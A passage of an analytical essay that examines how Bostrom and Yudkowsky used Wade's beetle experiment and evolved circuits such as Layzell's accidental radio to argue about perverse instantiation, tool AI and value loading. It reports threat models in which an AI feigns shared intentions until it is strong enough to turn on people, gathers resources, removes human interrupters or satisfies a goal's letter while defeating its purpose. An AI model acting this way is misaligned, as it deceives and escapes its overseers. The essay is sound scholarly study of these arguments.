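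Yudkowsky ends by recommending evolutionary biology as training for anyone who has to think about "other weird mindish processes that do not work like you do". He doesn't name AI, but a reader who guessed that he meant AI asked in the comments whether he had now prepared his audience enough to start discussing the subject.

Yudkowsky (2008) made the connection himself in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, an essay of 4 August that returned to the group selectionists and compared their reasoning to politics. A good argument can change what happens in politics because the people who decide can hear it, but arguments have no comparable role in natural selection. "There's a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI," he wrote, in the text reproduced at Read the Sequences. He then extended the point to optimism in general, which he described as ranking the possible outcomes by one's own preferences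 and choosing from that list.

The example became standard among his readers. LessWrong's wiki entry *Group Selection* called the episode a "clear-cut case in point" of the dangers of anthropomorphism. At least one contributor, Phil Goetz, disagreed and added a section with the contrary view, but another editor later undid his changes.

The lesson changes when it is applied to AI, because a programmer chooses the criterion, while a biologist has no control over what natural selection favours. A biologist who wrongly expects restraint from foxes can correct himself by leaving his own preferences out of his predictions. If a programmer assumes that the machine will meet her criterion in the way she finds natural, discarding her preferences won't help, because they contain what she forgot to write down. She has to get them into the machine. Wade's experiment helps connect the two cases, since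 a person chose the number that determined which beetles lived or died out, though he wasn't the person whose hopes were disappointed.

Yudkowsky wrote a paper about this second version of the lesson in 2011. Bostrom credits the beetles to a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky, most likely this one. A LessWrong post announced it as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, but the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence printed it as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). A commenter on the post recalled that Yudkowsky had also presented it at the Winter Intelligence Conference, which Bostrom's institute held in Oxford that January, so Bostrom could easily have come across it.

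The printed version is an unlikely source for the beetles. It is six pages long, and none of its nine references is to Wade or to any other work on evolution. According to its abstract, it is a much-shortened form of a longer paper on the Singularity Institute's website. If Bostrom took the beetles from this work, he probably took them from the long version.

According to the abstract, people who first hear about the problem of making a superintelligent AI turn out well tend either to propose a simple design that they think will be enough or to say that constraining an AI is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky thinks the problem has a solution, but not a simple one. He recommends that the AI learn human values in detail and adopt them as the starting point for further reflection. "Keep the number of adults low" is the kind of short instruction he was worried about. Low adult numbers are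 easy to measure and select for, but the instruction leaves out nearly everything a person would care about in how the beetles achieved them.

One critic, whose comment a reader reposted under the announcement, asked whether anybody was still seriously proposing simple goals and called the idea a straw man. The critic said that even Hibbard had meant something complex when he wrote about keeping people happy, although he had explained it badly. Wade's beetle experiment doesn't settle that objection, because he selected by a single number. It is evidence about what happens when a criterion leaves almost everything out, but it doesn't show how much better a long and careful criterion would do.

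## How did Bostrom use the experiments in Superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described Wade's beetles and the Sussex circuits together in a text box headed "Strange solutions from blind search". The book is about what might happen once someone builds a machine far more intelligent than people in nearly every field, and whether its makers could control it. The box is on pages 154 and 155 of the Oxford University Press edition, in a chapter on which kind of superintelligence would be safest to build. A reader might expect it some thirty pages earlier, in the chapter on goals that go wrong.

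### Perverse instantiation

In chapter 8, Bostrom asks whether catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. One way it could happen is perverse instantiation, in which the machine meets its goal as the programmers wrote it, but in a way that violates their intentions (p. 120).

Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make us smile. It paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that even this would be a fairly inefficient way to produce pleasure, and that the machine could do better by copying people's minds into computers and replaying one minute of drugged bliss for ever. Each correction blocks one way of reaching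 the goal but leaves others open. The example closely resembles the tiny smiling faces that Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about in 2006.

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine might know this was not what anybody meant (p. 121). But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would use that knowledge only indirectly. For instance, it could pretend to share their intentions until it was too strong for them to stop.

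In the main text of the chapter (pp. 115–126), Bostrom argues entirely from imagined cases and includes no results from evolutionary searches. He states a goal, thinks of an easier or more thorough way to meet it, and invites the reader to try again. He also warns that failing to find a loophole proves little, because a superintelligence may find one that people can't (p. 122). Layzell's work would have been a useful real example here. He had looked for loopholes in his scoring formula and had blocked mains hum, but some of his circuits still scored well by picking up radio signals.

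At the end of chapter 7, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might pursue its goals by exploiting physical phenomena nobody has discovered yet (p. 114). He gives no example there either, though he could have used Thompson's chip. The physics in the chip was not new, but Thompson's circuit relied on effects that the chip's designers had meant users to ignore.

### Karnofsky's proposal

In Chapter 10, Bostrom compares four kinds of superintelligence. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of broad, long-term aims. Tool AI computes answers for its user and isn't built to pursue goals of its own. In an endnote on page 286, Bostrom credits the suggestion of tool AI to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had written about it in 2012.

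The idea is attractive because people already use a lot of software, such as Excel, that does what they want and has no goals of its own. If the danger comes from building something like an artificial person, with beliefs and desires, perhaps nobody should build one. Engineers could instead make programs like a flight control system or a virtual assistant, only more flexible and capable.

Bostrom's reply begins with the phrase "simply does what it is programmed to do" (p. 151). All software does this in the sense that its code determines its behaviour, and that includes the most dangerous software. But software often doesn't do what its programmers intended, which is the more useful sense of the phrase. Ordinary programs fail all the time, and people survive the failures because the programs can't do very much. Their good record is therefore little evidence about software that could do a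 great deal. He allows a possible exception for weak software attached to powerful equipment. In 1979 a computer fault led the North American air defence command to report a full-scale Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile that did not exist.

Bostrom thinks a large collection of narrow programs could not do the work instead, because an economy contains too many different tasks and they keep changing. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. One of the most valuable of those tasks is writing software, and a program that is good at it might be able to improve itself.

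He then considers how much of the thinking a programmer hands over to the machine (p. 152). In classical software development, the programmer understands the task well enough to spell out every step. With a simple spam filter, she decides how the program classifies messages, and a training process adjusts the weight of each clue. A more advanced filter discovers new clues, and a still more advanced one reasons about what the messages contain. At the far end, the programmer writes only a formal test of success, and the machine searches for something that passes it.

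Thompson and Layzell worked at this far end, though their programs were very weak. Each wrote a formula for scoring circuits and let the computer find the circuits. This explains why Bostrom put their experiments in a chapter on tools. Layzell's program was laboratory software that nobody would describe as an agent. It returned a design when he ran it, which is more or less what Karnofsky proposed, but the design was not what he had wanted.

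### What could go wrong with a tool

A powerful search might return a solution that is, in Bostrom's words, "not just unexpected but radically unintended" (p. 153). A machine that carries out its own solutions could then cause a disaster, and so could one that only reports them, if the user trusts the plan and follows it.

The search could also cause harm before it finds any answer. A sophisticated search involves deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. If this planning is intelligent and draws on enough knowledge of the world, it may produce an unusual plan, such as acquiring more computers and removing potential interrupters, among whom Bostrom mentions human beings. Nobody asked for such a plan, and it is unrelated to the user's problem. It arises because it makes the search more likely to succeed, and by then the tool has begun to behave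 like an agent.

At this point Bostrom refers the reader to the box as evidence that open-ended searches produce strange solutions even in their present, limited forms. He then explains that those searches are harmless because they are too weak to discover a plan that would let a program take over the world. Such a plan would need very difficult steps, such as inventing a weapon several generations ahead of its time or running a propaganda campaign better than any that people have devised. To think of these steps, a machine would probably need a picture of the world at least as rich as a normal adult's, which he considered far beyond the AI of 2014. More computing power alone would not realistically close the gap, because the number of possible plans grows too fast to search by brute force (p. 155).

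Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one emerge by accident from a supposed tool. If designers kept an agent's values separate from its beliefs, they could inspect the criteria by which it would choose its actions, even though they might not foresee what it would come to believe or what situations it would meet. The apparent safety of a tool, he writes, "may be illusory" (p. 158). He says that more research is needed to determine which kind of system would be safest.

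### How far the circuits support this

The examples in the box bear only on unintended solutions. Bostrom offers only reasoning, and no experiment, for the danger from the search process itself. None of the searches in the box could show a search causing trouble while managing itself, because none of them managed itself. Thompson chose the population size, the mutation rate and the length of each test, and his program could not change them. The radio circuit used the computers next door, which resembles acquiring resources, but the program that was looking for circuits did not.

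A defender of tools could also find some support in the box. Layzell's program reported its results, and he examined them with an oscilloscope before anybody relied on them, which is the safeguard a tool is supposed to offer. He saw that some high-scoring circuits were not proper oscillators, and no harm came of it. Bostrom grants in an endnote that a user might spot the flaw in a proposed solution (p. 286). He thinks this would depend on how well people could understand the answer and how helpfully the machine chose which consequences to point out. A second machine could check the first, but then the user has to trust the second one. Several machines could check each other, but if they share a faulty definition of success, they may all approve the same faulty plan.

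The flaw in one of the box's searches was easy to see, but Thompson's chip shows why the safeguard might fail. People could test how the circuit responded to two tones, but after years of analysis they still couldn't fully explain how it kept time. If the search had produced a plan for an economy instead, its user would have had to decide whether to act on a plan that passed every available test but that nobody understood. So the disagreement with Karnofsky is largely about whether people could check a tool's answers once those answers were far better than their own.

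The circuits also limit what Bostrom can claim for the explicit agent, whose advantage is that people can read its final goal. Layzell could read his scoring formula, because he had written it, and it was short and precise, but a radio still earned credit under it. The goal "make us smile" in Chapter 8 is just as easy to read and has the same problem. Being able to read a goal helps if the designers fear that the machine has acquired one they never gave it, but much less if they gave it the wrong one. Bostrom writes only that a well-designed agent would let its makers predict something about the outcomes.

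### The box beside the original papers

Bostrom tells the story of the circuits in four short paragraphs. Some of the details differ from what the experimenters reported.

| Bostrom's account | The experimenters' account |
|---|---|
| The search found a tone circuit that worked without a clock | Thompson did not allow a clock, or any parts outside the chip |
| The circuit was between one and two orders of magnitude smaller than a human engineer would have needed | Thompson's best-known paper claims much less silicon, but gives no such figure |
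| Unconnected components took part through electromagnetic coupling or the power supply | Thompson suggested these as possible mechanisms |
| The successful oscillator turned out to be a radio | Bird and Layzell found the radios among the circuits that did not oscillate stably |
| Other circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope or a soldering iron was connected | Bird and Layzell report circuits that stopped working when somebody disconnected one |

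Thompson had ruled out the use of a clock, and an engineer who was allowed one would have found the task trivially easy. Bostrom calls a clock a component "normally considered necessary for this function", which makes it sound as though the search had discovered that engineers were wrong.

The estimate of size has the same weakness, and its origin is uncertain. By this estimate, the evolved circuit was one to two orders of magnitude, or ten to a hundred times, smaller. Bostrom attributes the estimate to "the researchers", and his endnote for the circuits cites "Thompson (1997)". His bibliography, on page 322, identifies this as "Artificial Evolution in the Physical World", a chapter in a book on evolutionary robotics, rather than the well-known conference paper from the same year. The estimate may come from that chapter.

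The same range was in print by 1998, when Taubes wrote in Discover that a human designer would need 10 to 100 times as many cells, or a clock. Taubes had interviewed Thompson, so the figure may well be Thompson's own. If so, Bostrom repeated the number but left out "or a clock". Davidson's New Scientist feature is a less likely source because his figure was for a later circuit.

Bostrom's account of the radio differs more from the original. In his version, the algorithm presents a successful solution, the researchers first conclude that it "should not work", and they then discover that it has become a radio and amplifies a stray signal to give the desired output. He puts "should not work" in quotation marks, but the phrase isn't in Bird and Layzell's description of the experiment. They do write that a simulation of the genuine oscillators failed to oscillate. Bostrom may have combined the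 successful circuits, which nobody could explain, with the unsuccessful radios, which people could explain.

The real result would have supported Bostrom's argument about tools better, because that argument needed an example of an unintended solution. If a radio produces the oscillation its user asked for, the user has got what he wanted in an odd way and may not mind. Layzell's radios scored well but were useless as oscillators, which is much closer to an unintended solution.

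The word "sensed" could mislead readers in another way. In chapter 8, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, perhaps because it knows that people are watching, and turns on them once it is strong (pp. 116–119). He doesn't connect this idea with the circuits, but a reader who remembers the passage might see an early sign of it in a circuit that could tell whether an oscilloscope was monitoring it. Bird and Layzell attributed the oscilloscope's effect to an electrical path to 0 volts and the soldering iron's to a disturbance in the power supply. Neither kind of circuit had gained any points by detecting anything.

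Most of these changes make the search look cleverer than it was, as the press reports of the 1990s and 2000s also did. Bostrom uses the word "cheat", though in quotation marks. His general statement still holds after the corrections, since some of these searches did satisfy a formal criterion in a way their users neither expected nor wanted.

### The beetles and the endnotes

Between the circuit and beetle examples, Bostrom discusses evolution in nature. It finds counterintuitive solutions there too, he writes, but people are so used to animals and plants that the results seem normal. In artificial selection experiments, researchers can set up conditions that are rare in nature and watch what happens.

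Bostrom says in an endnote on page 286 that he borrowed the beetle example from Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, and his bibliography lists the long version, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also cites Wade's original 1976 article and, for background in evolutionary theory, George Williams's 1966 book and a later work by Leigh.

Bostrom tells the story more carefully than Yudkowsky did in 2007. In his account, the populations selected for small size became smaller partly because the beetles had fewer offspring and took longer to develop. He calls these changes "benign" and says that somebody who naively treated evolution as a person might have expected them. The beetles also ate more of one another, which was the only change Yudkowsky had mentioned. In Bostrom's version, the naive prediction was partly right but missed the cannibalism. This makes the story a more useful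 warning for anyone who designs a test, because a designer who sees the expected result may stop looking for others.

Bostrom cites Yaeger's 1994 paper on PolyWorld, the simulation that produced cannibals, only in his endnotes. He cites it once next to the circuits and again after the beetles, as an example of simulated evolution with "sometimes strange results", but doesn't say what the results were. He refers to pages 13 and 14, although his bibliography puts the paper on pages 263 to 298 of the conference volume, so he had probably read a separate copy with its own page numbers.

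### Evolving an AI with human values

Bostrom returns to evolutionary search in chapter 12, which is about how to give an AI the values its makers want it to have, which he calls the value-loading problem. Programmers can't list every situation a superintelligence might meet, so they need a general rule for judging outcomes. A programmer who wants the machine to promote happiness has to define happiness in terms that reduce to mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. People find their own values simple only because they don't see their complexity, much as they don't notice the work their brains do when they look for pepper (p. 186).

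On pages 187 and 188, Bostrom rejects evolution as a way to produce a mind with the values its user wants, though it might seem promising because it has produced at least one species with human values. He refers back to the end of chapter 10 for the reason, which is that evolution, like other powerful searches, may find a candidate that passes the formal test but isn't what its user had in mind. This would be true whether the user wanted a mind with ordinary human values, a perfectly moral one or a perfectly obedient one.

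The user could avoid the risk with a test that captured everything people care about. But writing such a test is the value-loading problem again, so anyone who proposes evolution as the solution has assumed that the problem is already solved. This argument is stronger than the box alone could provide, because the circuits are only cases in which a test left something out, and each might have had a better test, as Leitl had pointed out about Thompson's chip. An engineer can improve the test for an oscillator or a tone detector until it is good enough, but Bostrom's point is that nobody knows how to write one for human values.

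The argument is less decisive against a looser use of evolution, in which people judge evolved minds by their behavior, as a breeder judges animals, without any formula. Bostrom doesn't discuss this in the passage on evolution, but he would probably answer with the treacherous turn, since a sufficiently intelligent candidate could behave well in order to be selected.

He also has an objection that doesn't depend on what the search finds. Natural evolution worked through an enormous amount of suffering, and he quotes a passage about animals that are eaten alive, starve or die of disease. Somebody who copied the process in a computer, with minds complex enough to feel anything, might cause suffering on a similar scale. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". In chapter 8 he had described a superintelligence that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study and then deletes them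 (p. 126). Thompson could discard more than 200,000 circuits without this worry, but people who ran a search with minds that can feel would be responsible for the harm even if the final product was exactly what they wanted.

### Evolution as a reason to think AI is possible

In chapter 2, Bostrom instead treats evolution as possible evidence that people can build human-level AI. He and the researcher Carl Shulman had already examined this question in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence? Evolutionary Arguments and Selection Effects*.

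The argument starts from evolution, a blind process that has produced human intelligence at least once. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it more efficiently. Alan Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he called the survival of the fittest a slow method and noted that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that will cure it. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that the existence of intelligent animals should give people great confidence that they could soon match them, just as birds had shown that heavy objects could fly.

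Bostrom thinks this inference is hasty (p. 24). Engineers have matched evolution at flight, sonar and magnetic navigation, but they are far behind it at growing a body from a single cell, at self-repair and at immune defence. Nobody knows in advance which group intelligence belongs to. At best, he says, evolution sets an upper limit on how hard the problem is, and that limit may be well above what engineers can do.

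A more specific version of the argument is that people could rerun evolution on a computer with genetic algorithms. Bostrom estimates what this would take in another box, on pages 25 and 26. He starts with 10¹⁹ insects and gives each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. He multiplies this by ten to cover other animals. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to simulate those 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real life.

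The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations per second, and the most detailed ones need around ten billion. Models that treat groups of neurons together may need as little as one operation per second for each neuron. Bostrom gives the total as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from his assumptions, but the lower one seems to be a slip, since 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 operation per second comes to 10³⁴.

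The fastest supercomputer in September 2013 reached 3.39 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Bostrom writes that computers had been becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and that a century of such progress would not close the gap. At that rate, computers would reach the printed figure of 10³¹ FLOPS in about 97 years and the corrected figure of 10³⁴ in about 117, so his conclusion fits the corrected figure better.

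An engineer wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste, however. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often worked against it, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of evolution also went into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Avoiding all this might reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude, or by twenty-five, and Bostrom says that nobody can tell which. That makes the estimate too uncertain to use for predicting when AI will arrive, since a reduction of five orders would bring 10³⁴ down to 10²⁹, which is still out of reach, while twenty-five would bring it down to 10⁹, which a cheap laptop can manage.

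A deeper difficulty is that every intelligent observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Suppose it happens on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where simple life begins. The inhabitants of that planet would see in their history that evolution produced intelligence, just as people on Earth do. If they reran the process on a computer, they might need about 10³⁰ attempts before it worked. So evolution's success on Earth does not show that it was likely to succeed. Bostrom thinks careful reasoning can partly get around this problem, for example by looking at traits related to intelligence that evolved more than once.

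Bostrom discusses what evolutionary search might achieve in chapter 2 and what it might get wrong in chapters 10 and 12. The warning depends to some extent on what search can achieve, since a search too weak to produce a mind can't produce a dangerous one. But he uses separate evidence for each. His discussion of feasibility on pages 23 to 28 relies on natural history and arithmetic about neurons, and doesn't mention the circuits. A successful search over a hundred logic cells would have given him very little evidence about whether a search could produce a mind.

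### Two readers

The writer Steven Johnson begins "Superintelligence Now!", an essay in the online magazine *How We Get To Next*, with the evolved radio. He suggests that if machines ever enslave humanity, the last historians may look back on this obscure experiment as an omen. He says Bostrom mentions it in passing in the "opening chapters" of *Superintelligence*, but the mention is in the tenth of fifteen chapters.

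The mistake fits how Johnson uses the story. The opening chapters discuss how superintelligence might come about, and he treats the radio as a lesson about that. He writes that people will probably need some sort of evolutionary algorithm to build a machine that thinks better than they do, and may then be unable to understand how it works. Bostrom did not claim this. He considered evolution as one possible method among several, found the evidence indeterminate, and used the radio to argue about tools.

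Johnson also describes the circuit as working better than it did. In his account it produced a reliable sine wave, more or less indistinguishable from the output of an oscillator designed by human engineers, but the real radios gave a weak and unsteady signal. Bostrom had already made the result sound better by calling it "the desired oscillating output", and Johnson's description goes further.

Johnson finds it most frightening that the circuit used equipment nobody had thought of as part of the experiment. He describes this as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation", and imagines a later machine taking over the stock market or the internet in the same way. But the transistors were real, so there was no simulation to escape from. The radio waves were in the room from the start, and the experimenters were wrong about what could affect the circuit.

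Bostrom is more careful about motives than the journalists who had written that the circuit cheated. The danger he describes is that an AI will obey an order to build an oscillator, but turn the entire planet into a circuit for generating sine waves because nobody framed the objective clearly enough. He would mostly call this infrastructure profusion, his term for a machine that converts everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal (p. 123). The failure in the laboratory was different, because the circuit took a short cut and used only what was already around it.

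*Surprising examples of non-human optimization* is a LessWrong post requesting more stories of the same kind. Its writer lists Bostrom's circuits first, but says they were meant to produce an "oscilloscope", the instrument Layzell used to look at them. For further reading, the writer links to Bird and Layzell's paper on the radio they found and to a popular retelling of Thompson's tone discriminator experiment on Damn Interesting.

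The post is about its writer's fascination with solutions that people are "just not capable of conceiving", not about risk. The writer expects such solutions to make much of technology impossible for humans to understand. The other examples include a program that learned to play Nintendo games and began to exploit bugs its creator hadn't known about, Eurisko's unexpected way of winning a strategy game, and slime mould, which can map out subway routes. A commenter questioned the slime mould example, arguing that its routes are much the same as those of human planners and so are no surprise.

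Another commenter doubted how good the surprising designs were because, as they understood it, many chips optimised in a simulator worked badly in the real world. Some had worked only because of bugs in the simulator, and others were real solutions but not robust enough to be useful. Thompson tested his circuits on a real chip, which ruled out simulator bugs, but his circuit still lacked robustness and began to make mistakes when the chip became too warm or too cold. In his box, Bostrom praises the economy of evolved designs but doesn't mention this limitation.

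## Do the experiments show unpredictability, literal-mindedness or the power of search?

Bostrom's box opens by describing solutions that meet a formal criterion in a very different way than the user "expected or intended". A solution can be unexpected and still do what the user intended. Thompson's circuit did the job he had set, though he did not expect it to use unconnected cells. Layzell neither expected nor intended a radio. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), an online list, also covers both "goal misspecification" and "successful optimization". An engineer would want to prevent the first and would welcome the second, so it is hard to draw a lesson from a list that mixes them.

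In the table below, a result counts as evidence of unpredictability if the experimenter did not foresee how it would be achieved, of literal-mindedness if it defeated the user's purpose, and of the power of search if it was better for the user than a human design.

| Example | Unforeseen means? | Defeated purpose? | Better than a human design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | Yes, in detail | No | Perhaps smaller, under Thompson's limits |
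| Layzell's ten working oscillators | Yes, nobody could fully explain them | No | No |
| The radio | Yes | Yes | No |
| Circuits that needed the oscilloscope | Apparently | Yes, if the user wanted a circuit that worked alone | No |
| Oscillators that a soldering iron could stop | Apparently | No, but they were fragile | No |
| Wade's small beetle populations | Yes for an earlier school of biologists, unknown for Wade | Partly, for some breeders | No human design to compare |
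| Cannibals in PolyWorld | Yes | No, they had no task | No human design to compare |

Nearly every example surprised somebody, because people don't pass on stories about searches that produced obvious results. No example clearly passes all three tests.

### What the experimenters did foresee

Thompson had dropped the usual design rules because he expected the search to find circuits that people would not design. He correctly predicted the kind of solution, but he could not have predicted which cells it would use. Layzell also anticipated the right kind of problem. He knew that a circuit might score well by picking up a stray signal, and he guarded against mains hum but not against signals from the computers in the room.

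So the results were unpredictable only in a limited sense, since these experimenters could have said roughly what kind of result might occur, but not which specific one would. That is still a practical problem, because an engineer has to block specific loopholes.

Bird and Layzell give a reason why more care would not entirely solve the problem. They cite the biologist Richard Lewontin, who pointed out that the world can be divided into ecological niches in infinitely many ways, and that only the presence of an organism shows which of them are really niches. They think the same is true of the things a circuit might sense. Nobody can list them all beforehand, because what counts as a signal depends on the circuit. This argument is convincing about complete lists, but a partial list could still have included radio interference, a familiar problem in electronics.

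### Whose purpose?

The radio is the best example of literal-mindedness among the circuits, but Layzell had deliberately rewarded noise, so it is fair to ask how much of the result he had asked for. His formula helps to answer this. For any frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in the 20 samples, and *k* a constant. A circuit that merely amplified noise could earn the first term, and Layzell meant it to, as a first step towards oscillation. He meant the second term for oscillators. A circuit that relayed a fairly steady signal from a nearby computer could earn that too, and this is where the score and his purpose came apart.

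The formula also shows a limit to the example. The ten real oscillators produced a stronger signal than the radios, so they did better on the first term and probably no worse on the second. The radios should therefore have scored lower. The search had settled for second best. The number −16 in the five-bit example was different, because it had the highest score available. A more thorough search would have been more likely to return −16, but it might well have replaced the radio with an oscillator. (It might also have found a better radio.)

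Thompson had also encountered literal-mindedness when "useless" circuits earned points for copying their input, until he recalibrated the score. As with the radio, the search got stuck on these circuits even though others would have scored higher. Bostrom doesn't mention them, although they fit his argument better than the tone discriminator does.

The finished tone discriminator did what Thompson wanted, so for him it was not an example of literal-mindedness. It could be one for a company that sold it to decode data sent over a telephone line, a use Thompson suggested for such a circuit. The company would need it to work in a cold room and on every copy of the chip. The same string of 1,800 bits would not have met that need, although it passed the test.

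Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, presented the radio to makers of interactive art as a system that could construct its own sensor without a human designer. They were looking for ways to build artworks that might do something new. An artist with that aim would have been delighted by the same circuit.

Only the oscilloscope helped a circuit to work, although the soldering iron case looks similar. A circuit that relied on the oscilloscope could perform well while being measured and fail on its own, so anyone who wanted a circuit to use elsewhere would not have got one. The soldering iron contributed nothing, and switching it off merely disturbed circuits that were already delicate. Those circuits lacked robustness, a problem that carefully designed human products also have.

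The beetles are harder to classify, because Wade selected for small populations and got them, through a mixture of reduced fertility, slower development and cannibalism. The result defeats a purpose only if we imagine a breeder who wanted something more. A breeder who wanted a strain that reproduced slowly would have welcomed the first two changes but not the cannibalism. One who only wanted to keep numbers down might not have minded it, and the objector in *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* took that view.

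Yaeger's cannibals had no task beyond survival, and they survived.

### How much the searches achieved

Of the three claims, the power of search has the least support here. Thompson described his problem as "simple, but not toy" and as a first step towards pattern recognition, with no immediate use intended. The task was hard mainly because of the rules he set. His best evidence for the power of search was the circuit's small size, and he called it "a surprising feat" that 32 cells could do the job.

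Yet the score had no term for circuit size. Thompson offered the explanation that designs in searches like his tend to evolve so that mutations harm them less, which can happen if fewer cells matter. Each new string had an average of 2.7 mutations among its 1,800 bits. By a rough calculation, if any mutation in a cell that matters does damage, only about 7% of offspring would have escaped damage had all 100 cells mattered, compared with about 42% if only 32 did. A small circuit could therefore have spread because mutations were less likely to damage its offspring.

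Thompson also accepted that a genius designer might beat his comparison, but an ordinary designer might too. His set-up did not prevent the chip from making its own clock. An odd number of inverters (cells that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) in a loop will switch back and forth while the power is on. Five of them, with a delay of 5 nanoseconds each, would complete a cycle every 50 nanoseconds. That makes 10,000 cycles during the high half of the 1 kHz wave and 1,000 during the high half of the 10 kHz wave. A chain of twelve stages, each halving the frequency of the one before, would switch its last stage for the slow wave but not for the fast one. At four or five cells per stage, the design might need sixty or seventy cells, about twice as many as the evolved circuit. This is only a sketch, and the wiring could take up many more cells, but it makes the estimate in Bostrom's box, that a human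 design would be ten to a hundred times larger, look doubtful.

Layzell's ten working oscillators had a better practical motive, since manufacturers usually have to supply large capacitors separately from the chip, at some expense. But the oscillators' frequency depended on the particular transistors used, so nobody could sell them as timing circuits. The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft is better evidence of the power of search than anything in the box.

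Nor do the beetles help. Anyone who wants fewer beetles in a jar can take some out.

### Why an argument for danger needs all three

If a search is unpredictable but reliably gives people what they want, they have reason to test its results but little reason to fear it. Nobody could have predicted the design of Thompson's circuit, but connecting it to an oscilloscope was enough to show that it worked. A literal-minded search without much power produces bad products, such as a sorting program that returns an empty list, and people find the fault and try again. Engineers want a search that is powerful without being unpredictable or literal-minded.

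The claims are more worrying in combination. If a search is both literal-minded and unpredictable, its user can't close every loophole beforehand, as Layzell found. More power can also make a literal-minded search's answers worse. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand does a job properly and scores well, while one in a million exploits a loophole and scores even higher. A search that tries a thousand candidates at random has about a 63% chance of finding a proper solution and only a 0.1% chance of finding the loophole. A search that tries ten million will almost certainly find both and return the loophole, so a user who buys a faster computer can get a worse result from a score that had always seemed to work.

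*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an online essay, makes a similar argument about searching possible futures for one that people would like. Some futures might look wonderful but be terrible. An unlimited search risks picking one of them, so the essay recommends constrained or imperfect searches. The radio doesn't illustrate this risk, since it probably wasn't the best circuit by Layzell's score.

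These properties are also hard to separate because leaving the means open can help the search. Thompson advised letting evolution solve a problem in as many ways as possible, because "the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find". His own score left open which tone should produce the high voltage, and he didn't mind which he got. But a user who leaves the means open will sometimes allow one that she would have minded. Ruling it out requires her to think of it, and may also remove some of the paths by which the search could have succeeded.

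Bostrom's argument depends on a solution that meets the criterion, defeats its purpose and does enormous damage. The experiments in his box support the first two of these conditions.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| A search can return a solution that its user did not expect | All the experiments in the box |
| The solution can meet the criterion and defeat the purpose | The radio, once its story is corrected, and part of the beetle result |
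| A much stronger search could return such a solution with catastrophic effects | Reasoning |
| People would fail to notice the fault in time | Reasoning, since Layzell did notice |

Bostrom's box supports the second step less well than it could have, because it presents the radio as a successful oscillator. The aircraft brake example collected by Lehman and colleagues, in which the software overflowed, would have been a better choice because its nearly perfect score came from a force that would have wrecked the aircraft.

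Bostrom acknowledges the gap at the third step, saying that the searches of his day were harmless because they were weak. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, treats power as a separate premise: a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Another premise is that a system's abilities do not determine its goals. The outline traces these premises to chapters 6 and 7, and the circuits do not appear until chapter 10. A reader could accept or reject both premises regardless of what they thought of the experiments in the box.

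### The mistake of picturing a designer

The examples can also be read as a warning against a single mistake, picturing a search as a human designer. Bostrom's wording supports this reading well. He calls the solutions "non-anthropocentric", ends his account of the circuits with the limits of "human design-thinking", and ends his account of the beetles with what somebody who anthropomorphized evolution would have expected.

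This reading connects the three claims fairly well. People are surprised by how a search reaches its result because they ask how they would have done it themselves. They leave requirements unstated because a human engineer would take them for granted, and a human engineer asked for an oscillator would not build a radio. They also underrate what a search can find if they assume that it keeps to designs people know how to analyse. The reading explains especially well why Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used the beetles, which do poorly on all three tests but are more clearly documented than any of the circuits as a case where people expected the wrong thing.

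Anthropomorphism explains less about the radio. Layzell expected his search to score points in any way it could, whether or not he intended it. He blocked the loophole he could think of but missed another. Someone who has stopped anthropomorphizing can still be surprised, because there are too many possibilities to check.

People can be literal-minded as well. In an endnote on page 282, Bostrom imagines officials who carry out a leader's project in a way that "respects the letter but not the spirit" of the instructions. Someone who pictured the search as a cynical human being might therefore have predicted the radio quite well, but would have been wrong about the cause. A cynical official understands the spirit of the instructions and has his own reasons for ignoring it. Layzell's program had neither the understanding nor the reasons, so it could not have been persuaded or shamed into doing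 better.

The warning against anthropomorphism weakens the examples as evidence of the search's power as often as it strengthens them, because writers who picture a cunning designer tend to overrate the search. Bostrom's box compares the algorithm to MacGyver, the television hero who escapes from danger with improvised gadgets. Bird and Layzell prefer the biologist François Jacob's more modest image of evolution as a tinkerer who uses whatever is to hand, but this still treats evolution as a person. Yaeger hoped that his simulated organisms would teach people about animal behaviour without the usual tendency to anthropomorphize, but he named them joggers and cannibals.

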